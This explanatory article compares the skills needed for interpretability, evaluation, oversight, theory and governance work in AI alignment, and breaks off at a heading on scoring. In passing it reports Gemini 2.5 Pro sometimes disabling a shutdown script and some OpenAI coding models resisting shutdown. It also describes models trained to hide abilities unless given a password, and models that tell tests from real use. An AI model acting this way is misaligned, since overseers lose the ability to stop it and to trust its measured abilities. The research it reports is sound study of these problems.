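# How skill requirements differ across interpretability, evaluations, theory and governance work in AI alignment

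## What are the main kinds of alignment work, and how can their skills be compared?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in line with what people intend or value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Because alignment is a propensity, a very capable system can still be badly aligned. The definition leaves open whose intentions count (the developer's, the user's, a whole society's), and researchers disagree about whether alignment can ever be finally solved. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) disputes the common view that alignment can be solved once and development can then continue safely. It argues that general guarantees may be unavailable for a complex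 system even after people have agreed on a target and held the environment fixed.

Alignment work spans several agendas, meaning lines of research that each have their own question, methods and standard of success. Depending on the agenda, researchers might study the numbers inside a model, recruit human volunteers or prove theorems. Five agendas give a fair picture of the range: mechanistic interpretability, model evaluation, scalable oversight, agent foundations and technical governance. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also lists work on robustness, cooperation between AI systems, and controlling systems that nobody trusts.

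### Some machine-learning vocabulary

Most of this work concerns neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. The weights aren't written by hand but learned through a training procedure, which adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the network's mistakes. "Parameters" is the general word for weights and the other numbers a network learns this way. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next.

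A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text that can write, translate or summarise text. Developers first pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a task or a style of behaviour, using far less computing power. One common kind of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the outputs that people prefer, so it works only as well as those people can judge the outputs.

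A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes this from open source, because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training pipeline, and adds that a developer cannot take a release back. Researchers who have the weights can read the model's activations and fine-tune it, while those with ordinary access to a closed model can mostly just send it text and study the replies.

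### Five agendas

Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out how it solves a whole class of problems. Typically they split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. A popular test is to copy activations from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher runs the prompt "the capital of Italy is", copies some of the activations into a run of "the capital of France is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. A finished piece of work consists of a claim about a mechanism and evidence that altering the mechanism changes the model's behaviour as predicted. In one well-known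 case, researchers worked out that a small network had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with a Fourier transform, a technique based on waves, instead of carrying as a person would.

The typical error in this agenda is a false explanation that everyone finds convincing. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study in which human annotators read very different meanings into the same direction in a model's activations, depending on which data set the examples came from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity using the standard analysis. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. A simple classifier reading the activations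 could still tell positive from negative film reviews with some accuracy, though the network had learned nothing. Running the same analysis on a randomised copy of a network catches some of these errors, but it doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit one trained network equally well, which the paper treats as the deeper problem.

Model evaluators measure what a system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions, without necessarily explaining the mechanism behind it. They report the result together with those conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. To use that figure, a reader needs to know which software was tested, which tools the agent had, and how many attempts it made.

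An evaluator can calculate a score correctly and still misinterpret it. Psychologists, who have spent decades trying to measure traits nobody can observe directly, such as personality, use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this standard to language models, where a benchmark labelled "reasoning" may not cover reasoning well. Scores come out too high when the test questions were in the training data, and too low when the tester does a poor job of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that models more and more often distinguish a test from real use, which further complicates testing.

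Evaluations overlap with interpretability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about a model's internals are useful for debugging only if an experiment could in principle disprove them, and by that standard a good interpretability result is itself a measurement.

Scalable oversight tries to address the weak point of human feedback. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim of this work as designing procedures that let a weaker system, which may well be a person, reliably supervise a stronger one. One such procedure is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a good example of finished work in this area. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific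 and technological developments that the public rarely knows about. Two copies of the same model argued each pair in three short turns. Across five experiments, 507 human judges chose a statement and gave their confidence, then read the arguments and chose again.

In the main experiment, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, where the judge could question a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. That is evidence for debate, though 57.6% is not far above chance, and the debate group had more room to improve because it began about ten points lower. The usual mistake in this agenda is to credit the procedure with an effect that something else caused, such as the judges' existing beliefs. The team guarded against that by recording beliefs beforehand and having roughly half the judges start with the wrong one. They were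 less careful in describing the benefit as carrying over to related questions, since the p-value for that rise (from 50.56% to 58.43%) was 1.0, which provides no statistical support.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, reasoning and agency are in any capable system. It requires neither volunteers nor a language model. Demski and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pose one version of the question in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game and can try different buttons. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, so it is unclear what it means for the agent to choose the best action when its own choice is just one more fact about the world.

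A finished piece of work may be a definition, a theorem, or a proof that an attractive definition fails. The "five-and-ten problem" is an example of the last kind. A program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money counts. It searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five yields more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let P be the statement "taking the five yields 5, and taking the ten yields 0".

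- Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time the program finds it, and therefore takes the five.
- That makes P true. The part about the five is correct, and the part about the ten holds by default, since logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true.
- So a proof of P would guarantee P, and the program's own logic can establish this much.
- Löb's theorem (1955) now applies. If a formal system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P, then it can prove P. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "is provable".

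So P does have a proof, and a program with enough time to search always takes the five. Every step is valid, but the definition of choosing is at fault. Theorists can also write faulty proofs, but another mathematician can catch those. It is much harder to catch a sound theorem about a formal object that resembles no real system, because nothing in the mathematics shows the mismatch.

Finally, technical governance is technical work that makes it possible to design, check and enforce rules for AI. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues distinguish it from alignment research proper because it does not aim directly at making systems safer. It can show where a rule is needed (for instance, by tracking progress in video generation to anticipate deepfakes), help officials compare options, or provide ways to enforce rules. The work might produce a method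 for verifying a chip's location, or for auditing a model that the auditor can only query.

Such a tool can work technically without achieving its policy goal. Policymakers have taken up watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in AI-generated content, but Reuel and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods achieve what policymakers want or will survive better AI. A tool that works can also be misused. For example, hardware that reveals large private training runs could let someone spy on people using the same chips legitimately. Reuel and colleagues also include reliable evaluation in their catalogue of problems, so the same test can count as evaluation research or governance work, depending on who needs the answer.

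### Skill, taste and three types of researcher

Job descriptions tend to use "skill" for four different things: knowledge, practised skill, research taste and credentials. Knowledge is the easiest to acquire, since anyone can read about transplanting activations in an afternoon. Practised skill is the ability to transplant them in a real model and notice when the code gives wrong results without raising an error. Research taste is judgement about which questions and experiments are worth the effort. MATS, a mentorship programme for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its account of taste includes scoping a project sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance. Credentials are only evidence of the other three.

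Employers' tests show the difference. According to 80,000 Hours, the Google DeepMind safety team once said that a rough test for would-be research engineers was whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. That measures practised skill, regardless of degrees, but it doesn't measure taste, since someone else chose the paper. The same guide reports that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD. A doctorate might teach taste, select people who already had it, or just reassure employers, and the correlation alone can't separate these explanations. Theory jobs don't always require credentials. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that hires theorists, was open to people with no research background, and looked for creativity, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and long thought about alignment.

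People also differ in what they do with their skills. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), a MATS report by yams (a forum handle), Jones and colleagues, sorts researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiment and start new agendas. Iterators run experiments in quick succession, learning from each result. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute mainly by managing people and projects and by communicating. According to the report, few people fit a single type, and the types become less distinct with experience.

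These types are roles, and each agenda has a use for all of them. The report counts Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, both known for interpretability, as Iterators, along with Dan Hendrycks, who works in other areas. MATS describes its own research managers as amplifiers for security, alignment and governance alike. The types fit governance and theory least well, because the 2024 study dealt mainly with experimental work on current kinds of model and left governance organisations out of its analysis for lack of data. In agent foundations, an Iterator would have to be someone who works quickly through candidate definitions and counterexamples. That role is still recognisable, but it lacks experiments to correct wrong guesses.

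### What counts as evidence about skills

Job advertisements are plentiful and easy to count. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of listings from the 80,000 Hours job board, each tagged with one or a few skills. An advertisement lists what an employer asks for, which may differ from what the job uses, and these tags cover only the main requirements. Posts that organisations fill privately never appear, so senior roles are probably heavily underrepresented, according to the analysis. Big employers can also distort a category. Of 386 public-sector postings, 215 came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Software engineering appears in 23.6% of the public-sector postings, but in only 11.7% when the institute is excluded. Advertisements also measure openings rather than the number of workers. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from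 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found 331,445 US postings for AI development roles in 2025, but had to use employee profiles to estimate how many people do such work (about 519,000).

Interviews can reveal what job advertisements leave out, especially the reasons behind hiring decisions. They are the best available source on taste, which skill tags don't capture. But interviewees speak for organisations that already exist. One reader of the 2024 MATS report objected that asking current organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The samples are also small. yams and colleagues drew on 31 anonymous interviews, and MATS describes its later set as a synthesis of impressions, with little coverage of governance. Surveys of employers have similar limits. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations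 stressed that applicants should publish their work so that employers can see what they can do. This is sound advice for getting hired, but only indirect evidence of what the job requires.

Training guides are the only sources that spell out what a beginner should learn and in what order, but they are dated. The paper-reproduction test predates research teams' use of AI agents to implement entire features, so a few hundred hours of unaided coding is now a narrower measure of skill than it was.

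Of these sources, only researchers' careers follow a person from one agenda into another, so they are the most direct evidence of whether skills transfer. They show that a move is possible but not how often it fails, because people who gave up rarely write about it, and those who succeeded may have been unusual to begin with.

The remaining source of evidence is the work itself, since a published experiment or proof shows what somebody had to do, whatever the job advertisement listed. The debate study needed people who could write fair true-and-false pairs on unfamiliar science, run language models in bulk, recruit participants and handle the statistics. Its 17 authors include members of neuroscience laboratories as well as computer science departments. But papers leave out abandoned attempts, and whether one person could have done all of the work, or which ability was hardest to find, can't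 be determined from a list of 17 names.

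## What does a mechanistic interpretability researcher need to be able to do?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers spend much of their time running small experiments on activations, and a handful of standard experiments use most of the skills they need. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which every layer reads and adds to. These vectors typically contain 768 to 12,288 numbers, according to an introduction from Northeastern University. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict the next token.

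Most techniques rely on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. If that is right, the vectors for cheerful sentences lie further along some "happiness" direction than the vectors for gloomy ones. A researcher can look for that direction, measure along it, or shift the model's vectors along it. This takes linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. In a guide for newcomers last updated in September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, ranks linear algebra as by far the most valuable mathematics for the field. Beyond that and some probability, information theory, optimisation and calculus, he tells beginners not to bother with other mathematics unless they enjoy it.

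### Patching, probes and sparse autoencoders

Activation patching is the transplant from the earlier example, where activations from a prompt about Italy go into a run on a prompt about France. To turn it into a measurement, a researcher does the following:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and have the same number of tokens, so that every vector in one run has a counterpart in the other.
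2. Run both prompts, save all the activations, and record how strongly the model prefers "Rome" to "Paris" each time. Call these scores S(Italy) and S(France).
3. Run the France prompt again, but overwrite one vector with its counterpart from the Italy run. Call the new score S(patched).
4. Compute (S(patched) − S(France)) / (S(Italy) − S(France)). A result of 0 means the transplant did nothing, and 1 means that this one vector was enough to switch the answer.
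5. Repeat for every token at every layer.

GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that beginners often practise on, has 12 layers, so the five tokens of "The capital of France is" give 60 vectors to overwrite. Some of the results are trivial, because overwriting the country's vector in the earliest layers is much like retyping the prompt, and overwriting the last token's vector after the final layer just pastes in the answer. The layers in between are more informative. The effect moves there from the country's token to the last token, which shows roughly where the model transfers the information.

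A good software library reduces all this to a few lines of code. The harder part is causal reasoning, which Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, place at the centre of the field. Both prompts ask for a capital, so no transplant between them can reveal how the model represents the fact that the question is about capitals. To study that, the researcher needs a pair of prompts that ask for different things, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is". Experiments that delete a component can mislead in a different way, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the missing part, so a component the model normally relies on can look unnecessary.

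A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They collect labelled statements, run each one through the model, and save the vector x for its last token at some layer. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b, so that

p = σ(w · x + b)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here w · x means multiplying each number in x by its matching weight and adding up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far along it each vector lies.

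A researcher can fit a probe in seconds but needs some statistics to interpret it. With vectors of 3,584 numbers, a probe can almost always fit 1,000 statements perfectly, even with random labels, so the researcher has to judge it by its accuracy on new statements. If the true statements are mostly about geography and the false ones mostly about chemistry, the probe may have learned to detect the topic instead of truth. Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to run another causal experiment, changing the activations along w and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

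To train a probe, a researcher must already know which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find concepts without being told what they are. Reading individual neurons doesn't work well, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites each activation vector x as a much longer list h, consisting mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds x from it:

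h = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dh + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the constants b and c to make

|x − x̂|² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

as small as possible. The left-hand term penalises bad reconstructions. The other term penalises using many entries of h at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. If training succeeds, each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few directions (columns of D), drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers call the entries of h latents.

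The researcher then reads the passages where a given latent is largest and guesses what it stands for. This guess is easy to get wrong. Sharkey and colleagues describe annotators who interpreted the same direction differently depending on the data set. So the researcher tests the guess by using it to predict where the latent will appear in new text and how amplifying it will change the model's output. In his guide, Nanda advises beginners to learn to use autoencoders that others have trained rather than train their own. Using one still requires fluency with model internals in code: loading the right layer, editing a vector partway through a run, and noticing when the numbers look wrong. A common error is to use the wrong format for the special markers that separate a user's text from the model's reply. This makes the model only slightly worse but corrupts the results without any visible sign.

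### A worked exercise in steering

Nanda's guide includes a small exercise that draws on several of these skills. The learner asks a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs all 64 through GPT-2 Small, and saves the activations at a middle layer. The first token of each prompt is best left out, because its activations are often abnormally large. The learner then averages each group and subtracts:

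v = (average of the happy activations) − (average of the sad activations)

The result, v, is called a steering vector, and the subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common. If activation vectors had only three numbers, and the averages were (5, 2, 1) for happy prompts and (5, 2, −3) for sad ones, then v would be (0, 0, 4). While the model generates new text, the learner replaces each activation vector x at that layer with x + αv. The learner has to try several values of the multiplier α, because a small one may do nothing and a large one may produce gibberish. Another language model then rates how happy each output seems, and the ratings should rise.

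Rising ratings don't prove much yet. Perhaps the happy prompts had more exclamation marks, and v is partly a punctuation vector. A careful researcher would add some controls:

- **A random vector** of the same length as αv, to check that the direction matters and not just the size of the disturbance. Nanda recalls a method for removing knowledge from models that supposedly relied on a meaningful steering vector. Follow-up work found that a random vector worked just as well, provided it was large enough to break the model.
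- **A plain prompt** asking for cheerful text. If it works equally well, nobody has a practical reason to use the vector.
- **A negative α**, which ought to make the text sadder.
- **A separate score for coherence**, since a judge might give high marks to a string of happy words that makes no sense.
- **A random sample of outputs** that the researcher reads in full, on prompts that played no part in building v.

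*I Gave LLMs Emotional Damage*, a forum post, describes a bigger version of the experiment using Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model that represents each token with 3,584 numbers. Five pairs of opposite instructions, 20 questions and ten repetitions produce 1,000 pairs of responses, and a judge model scores each response for happiness. Because the happy and unhappy responses answer the same questions, differences in topic mostly cancel, which isn't guaranteed with 32 unmatched prompts on each side. But if a researcher uses the same judge to filter the training pairs and grade the results, any quirk of the judge will affect both.

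The arithmetic here is a subtraction and an addition. Most of the difficulty lies in working out what else could have produced the result.

### Learning the fast skills first

Nanda recommends spending at most a month (about 200 working hours) on the basics, for someone who already knows Python and some machine learning. In that time the learner writes a small language model from scratch and gets the core techniques working. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that the learner works in sprints of one to two weeks, reviews each sprint, and drops the project unless it is going very well.

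This order reflects how quickly researchers get feedback on each skill. They learn within minutes or hours whether their code runs and what a plot shows. They need days to find out whether an explanation makes sense to other people, and weeks to find out whether they should have abandoned a project. Coming up with good research ideas is the core of research taste, and it can take months to learn whether an idea was good. Nanda suggests aiming for a new plot every few minutes where the experiments are quick enough. At that rate a beginner gets dozens of corrections a day, compared with perhaps two or three a year from practising choosing research topics. So he advises beginners to rely on other people's ideas at first, by extending a published paper or taking a project idea from a mentor. To build taste faster, a student can write down what they expect the mentor to say before each meeting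 and study the predictions they got wrong.

This is the opinion of one experienced supervisor, Nanda, who says there is no single correct way to learn research. The categories also overlap, because some fast skills include slow ones. A researcher can interpret a single plot in minutes, but Nanda classes spotting a subtle illusion in it as a slow skill. AI tools have made writing experiment code, the fastest skill, easier. He credits them with a good part of his students' improvement, though he recommends re-implementing the key experiments by hand if an AI wrote most of the code.

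### Why researchers must doubt their own results

An interpretability researcher can believe a wrong explanation of a network for years, because the network works the same whether or not the explanation is right. Nanda tells beginners to treat every result as false until they have tried hard to disprove it, especially if it is exciting. Suppose, for example, that one exciting hypothesis in ten is true, and that an experiment confirms 80% of true hypotheses but also 20% of false ones. Out of 100 hypotheses, it would confirm eight true ones and 18 false ones, so a confirmed hypothesis would have only a 31% chance of being true.

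Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it judged them by the two quantities in the training formula, accurate reconstruction and few active latents. New designs improved these measures, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller reconstruction error mattered. Nanda (2025) said in his 1 December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he hadn't learned much in those six months.

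The team then started using "proxy tasks", which have an objective result and stand in for something the researchers eventually want to do. For instance, it had predicted that a probe built from a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because it would depend on cleaner concepts. This turned out to be mostly false. According to Nanda, sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but they did worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knew which concept to detect or change.

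By December 2025 the team had given up full reverse-engineering as its goal and turned to problems it could test on current models. Its researchers now try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve the model's internals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a series of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found what looked like confusion between two instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted under the same instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model. The Gemini investigation required researchers to form a hypothesis and design an experiment that could have refuted it, but it didn't require linear algebra.

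Proxy tasks can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it ought to lie, could score perfectly on a test but miss real deception. Researchers choosing a proxy therefore need much the same judgement as evaluators deciding what a benchmark measures.

### Full reverse-engineering or useful parts?

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published shortly after DeepMind's announcement, still defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives the programmer a little information but can also mislead them. A proper debugger, by contrast, exposes wrong assumptions that the programmer didn't know they were making. The essay also argues that future systems will probably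 differ a lot from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it will fail.

The essay responds to the charge that ambitious work lacks feedback by pointing to its demanding measures, such as faithfulness. To test faithfulness, researchers propose a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly produces some behaviour. They then replace the activations everywhere else in the model with their averages and check whether the behaviour survives. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple language task contained more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, the essay reports circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons, often simple enough to understand fully in a day. The comparison favours the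 smaller circuits, as the essay partly concedes, because the researchers got them by training new models with sparse connections rather than by taking apart an existing model. Every current technique still scores zero on the strictest tests of faithfulness.

One commenter on the essay doubted that the goal is coherent, because models absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might invalidate the answer. If the ambitious camp settles for more robust answers instead, the commenter saw little reason to distinguish it from the pragmatic camp. Another commenter replied that pragmatic methods are limited, because developers who use a signal from inside a model to improve the model reward versions that hide the signal. This commenter thought a deeper understanding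 might withstand that better. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticizes the incentives, arguing that interpretability takes more resources than prompting a model, so judging both by the same metric favors work that scores well, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding.

DeepMind's results show that one method did worse than simpler ones at finding concepts researchers already knew about. They don't refute the ambitious view, because complete understanding could still be possible. The circuit results don't prove that view either, because neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. For now the pragmatists have the better evidence, since their methods have already helped with models in public use, including in an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda's team accepts that part of the field should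 keep pursuing basic science, and the disagreement is mostly over how large that part should be.

The pragmatic and ambitious camps need somewhat different people. Pragmatic work favours someone who builds good data sets, knows how the latest models misbehave, takes rival methods seriously and can drop a favourite technique after two weeks. It requires only modest mathematics. Ambitious work requires training unusual small models from scratch and designing strict tests of faithfulness, and it leaves more room for theory. The essay's list of promising directions includes singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how networks generalise. One mathematician responded by asking whether explanations that each hold for a small region of the data can always be joined into a single global one, and was using sheaves, a tool from algebra and geometry for that kind of joining, to study the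 question. Nanda's advice to skip most mathematics suits a beginner in pragmatic work but would not suit that mathematician.

### What Anthropic looks for

Anthropic divides the work between scientists and engineers, but every team member writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results. *Research Scientist, Interpretability* requires a strong record of scientific research in any field, some previous work on interpretability, familiarity with Python, and comfort with messy experiments. Applicants should also like writing up their findings, including null ones. Anthropic still listed the same requirements in July 2026. The openness to other fields seems to be genuine, since most of the team in 2023 had earlier careers in fields such as physics, biology, neuroscience and software engineering.

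Engineers need a different balance of skills. In *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic asks for five to ten or more years of experience building software and states that applicants need no research experience. In another version of the advertisement, it does ask for some experience contributing to empirical AI research. Anthropic describes engineering as a bottleneck and mentions safety audits with deadlines. Much of the job is building infrastructure, such as tools that let researchers edit activations partway through a run, or pipelines that collect petabytes of activations from very large models.

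Someone who completed Nanda's programme of short projects would have a reasonable start on the scientist's job but would have learned little of what the engineer's job requires. He says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his own team turns down otherwise promising researchers. His curriculum prepares people for independent or academic research, whereas industry laboratories expect staff to work in a large codebase shared with hundreds of colleagues. He knows of no quick way to learn that other than doing it, ideally alongside a more experienced programmer.

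Anthropic's job advertisements also include work from both sides of the dispute over goals. They describe the team's aim as reverse-engineering trained models, which is the ambitious programme, but the engineers' duties include preparing interpretability tools for audits of models that the company is about to release.

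## What does it take to measure what an AI model can do?

Evaluators turn concerns about AI into measurements, and many of the possible errors occur before the statistical analysis. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is a useful example because it publishes its methods in detail, including its mistakes. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes humans.

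### From a worry to a set of tasks

One of METR's worries is that AI systems will take over AI research and development, and that progress will then outrun human supervision. Nobody can test that directly, so an evaluator first has to replace it with a claim that an experiment could disprove. "The model can do AI research" is too vague to test, but "Given standard tools and no help, the model completes at least half of the machine-learning tasks that take a skilled person eight hours" is specific enough. Writing such a claim takes knowledge of the threat and some conceptual clarity. Without them, an evaluator can produce an accurate score that is irrelevant to the original worry.

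Evaluators next need tasks. One of METR's public tasks gives the participant a language model with a scrambled version of the table that turns each token into its first activation vector, and the participant has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task should be self-contained, have clear success criteria and allow automatic scoring. It should also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

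Good task writers notice when an instruction has two reasonable readings, because a capable model may choose the wrong one and fail. They also notice gaps in the success criteria, which may let a weak model pass without doing the work.

The evaluator also needs a test environment, usually an isolated virtual computer with the files and tools for one task. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to that computer and returns the results. Building these is ordinary infrastructure engineering, but if it is done poorly, runs can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a crashed server or a missing file. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one evaluation should take about a day, but in practice things break and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

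### How human working times become a difficulty scale

METR measures how hard a task is by paying people to do it and timing them. These "baseliners" are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's guess or the time a tester needed while checking the task.

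METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the same squeezing function that a linear probe uses. The fitted parameters are h, the model's 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

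A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

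Collecting baselines is more like running an exam than programming. Somebody has to recruit suitable people, pay them in a way that doesn't reward slowness, and decide how to handle those who give up. The resulting times are noisy. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably listed that way partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

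Other errors have the opposite effect. Suppose five people try a task, four give up, and the fifth finishes in three hours. Counting only successes makes this a three-hour task, though most skilled people would need longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The baseliners are also newcomers to each problem. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks an expert who already knew the project would be faster, so a "two-hour task" may take that expert much less than two hours.

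Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how METR collected its human times and warns that models may have seen some tasks in training. METR checked the second point by dropping the public tasks, about 15% of the total. The 50% horizon changed by 5–10% for most models, but for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, it fell from about 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of optimisation tasks, including the one with the damaged language model. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of them, and the model is good at optimisation generally, so METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

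Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, the relationship is close to what METR assumes. So a model whose time horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

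### Elicitation

Underestimating a model's ability because of poor elicitation is the dangerous error in safety testing, since others may later bring out that ability with better prompts, tools or training.

A model's measured ability once depended heavily on the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a GPT-3 model correctly answered 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems, and 78.7% when the researchers added the sentence "Let's think step by step." An evaluator who had stopped at the first figure would have badly underestimated the model. Current models reason at length without the reminder, so adding it is now much less useful.

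Changing only a model's tools can change how many problems it solves. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to fix 300 real software problems. It solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands designed for a language model, such as a file viewer that shows a limited number of lines and an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors.

Further training can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good worked answers, without the password, often restored the full ability. This is encouraging for evaluators who suspect a model of hiding abilities, but the researchers had deliberately trained these models to do so, and a model that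 learned to hide an ability in some other way might be harder to unlock.

What a model can do also depends on the number of attempts and the computing budget it is given. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Which rate matters depends on the threat. With five tries, an attacker who can see at once which attempt worked succeeds 67% of the time, while someone who must rely on the first answer succeeds 20% of the time.

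METR does its elicitation on a small development set. Its staff choose a scaffold, see how the model behaves, and fix failures that come from the setup, such as a tool call in the wrong format, before they run the larger test set. Keeping the sets separate matters because if someone tries 20 prompts on the test questions and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. Good elicitation takes familiarity with current models and the patience to work out why a run failed. It has no natural stopping point, since nobody can prove that a better prompt doesn't exist, so an honest report gives the effort spent along with the score.

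### Scoring and transcripts

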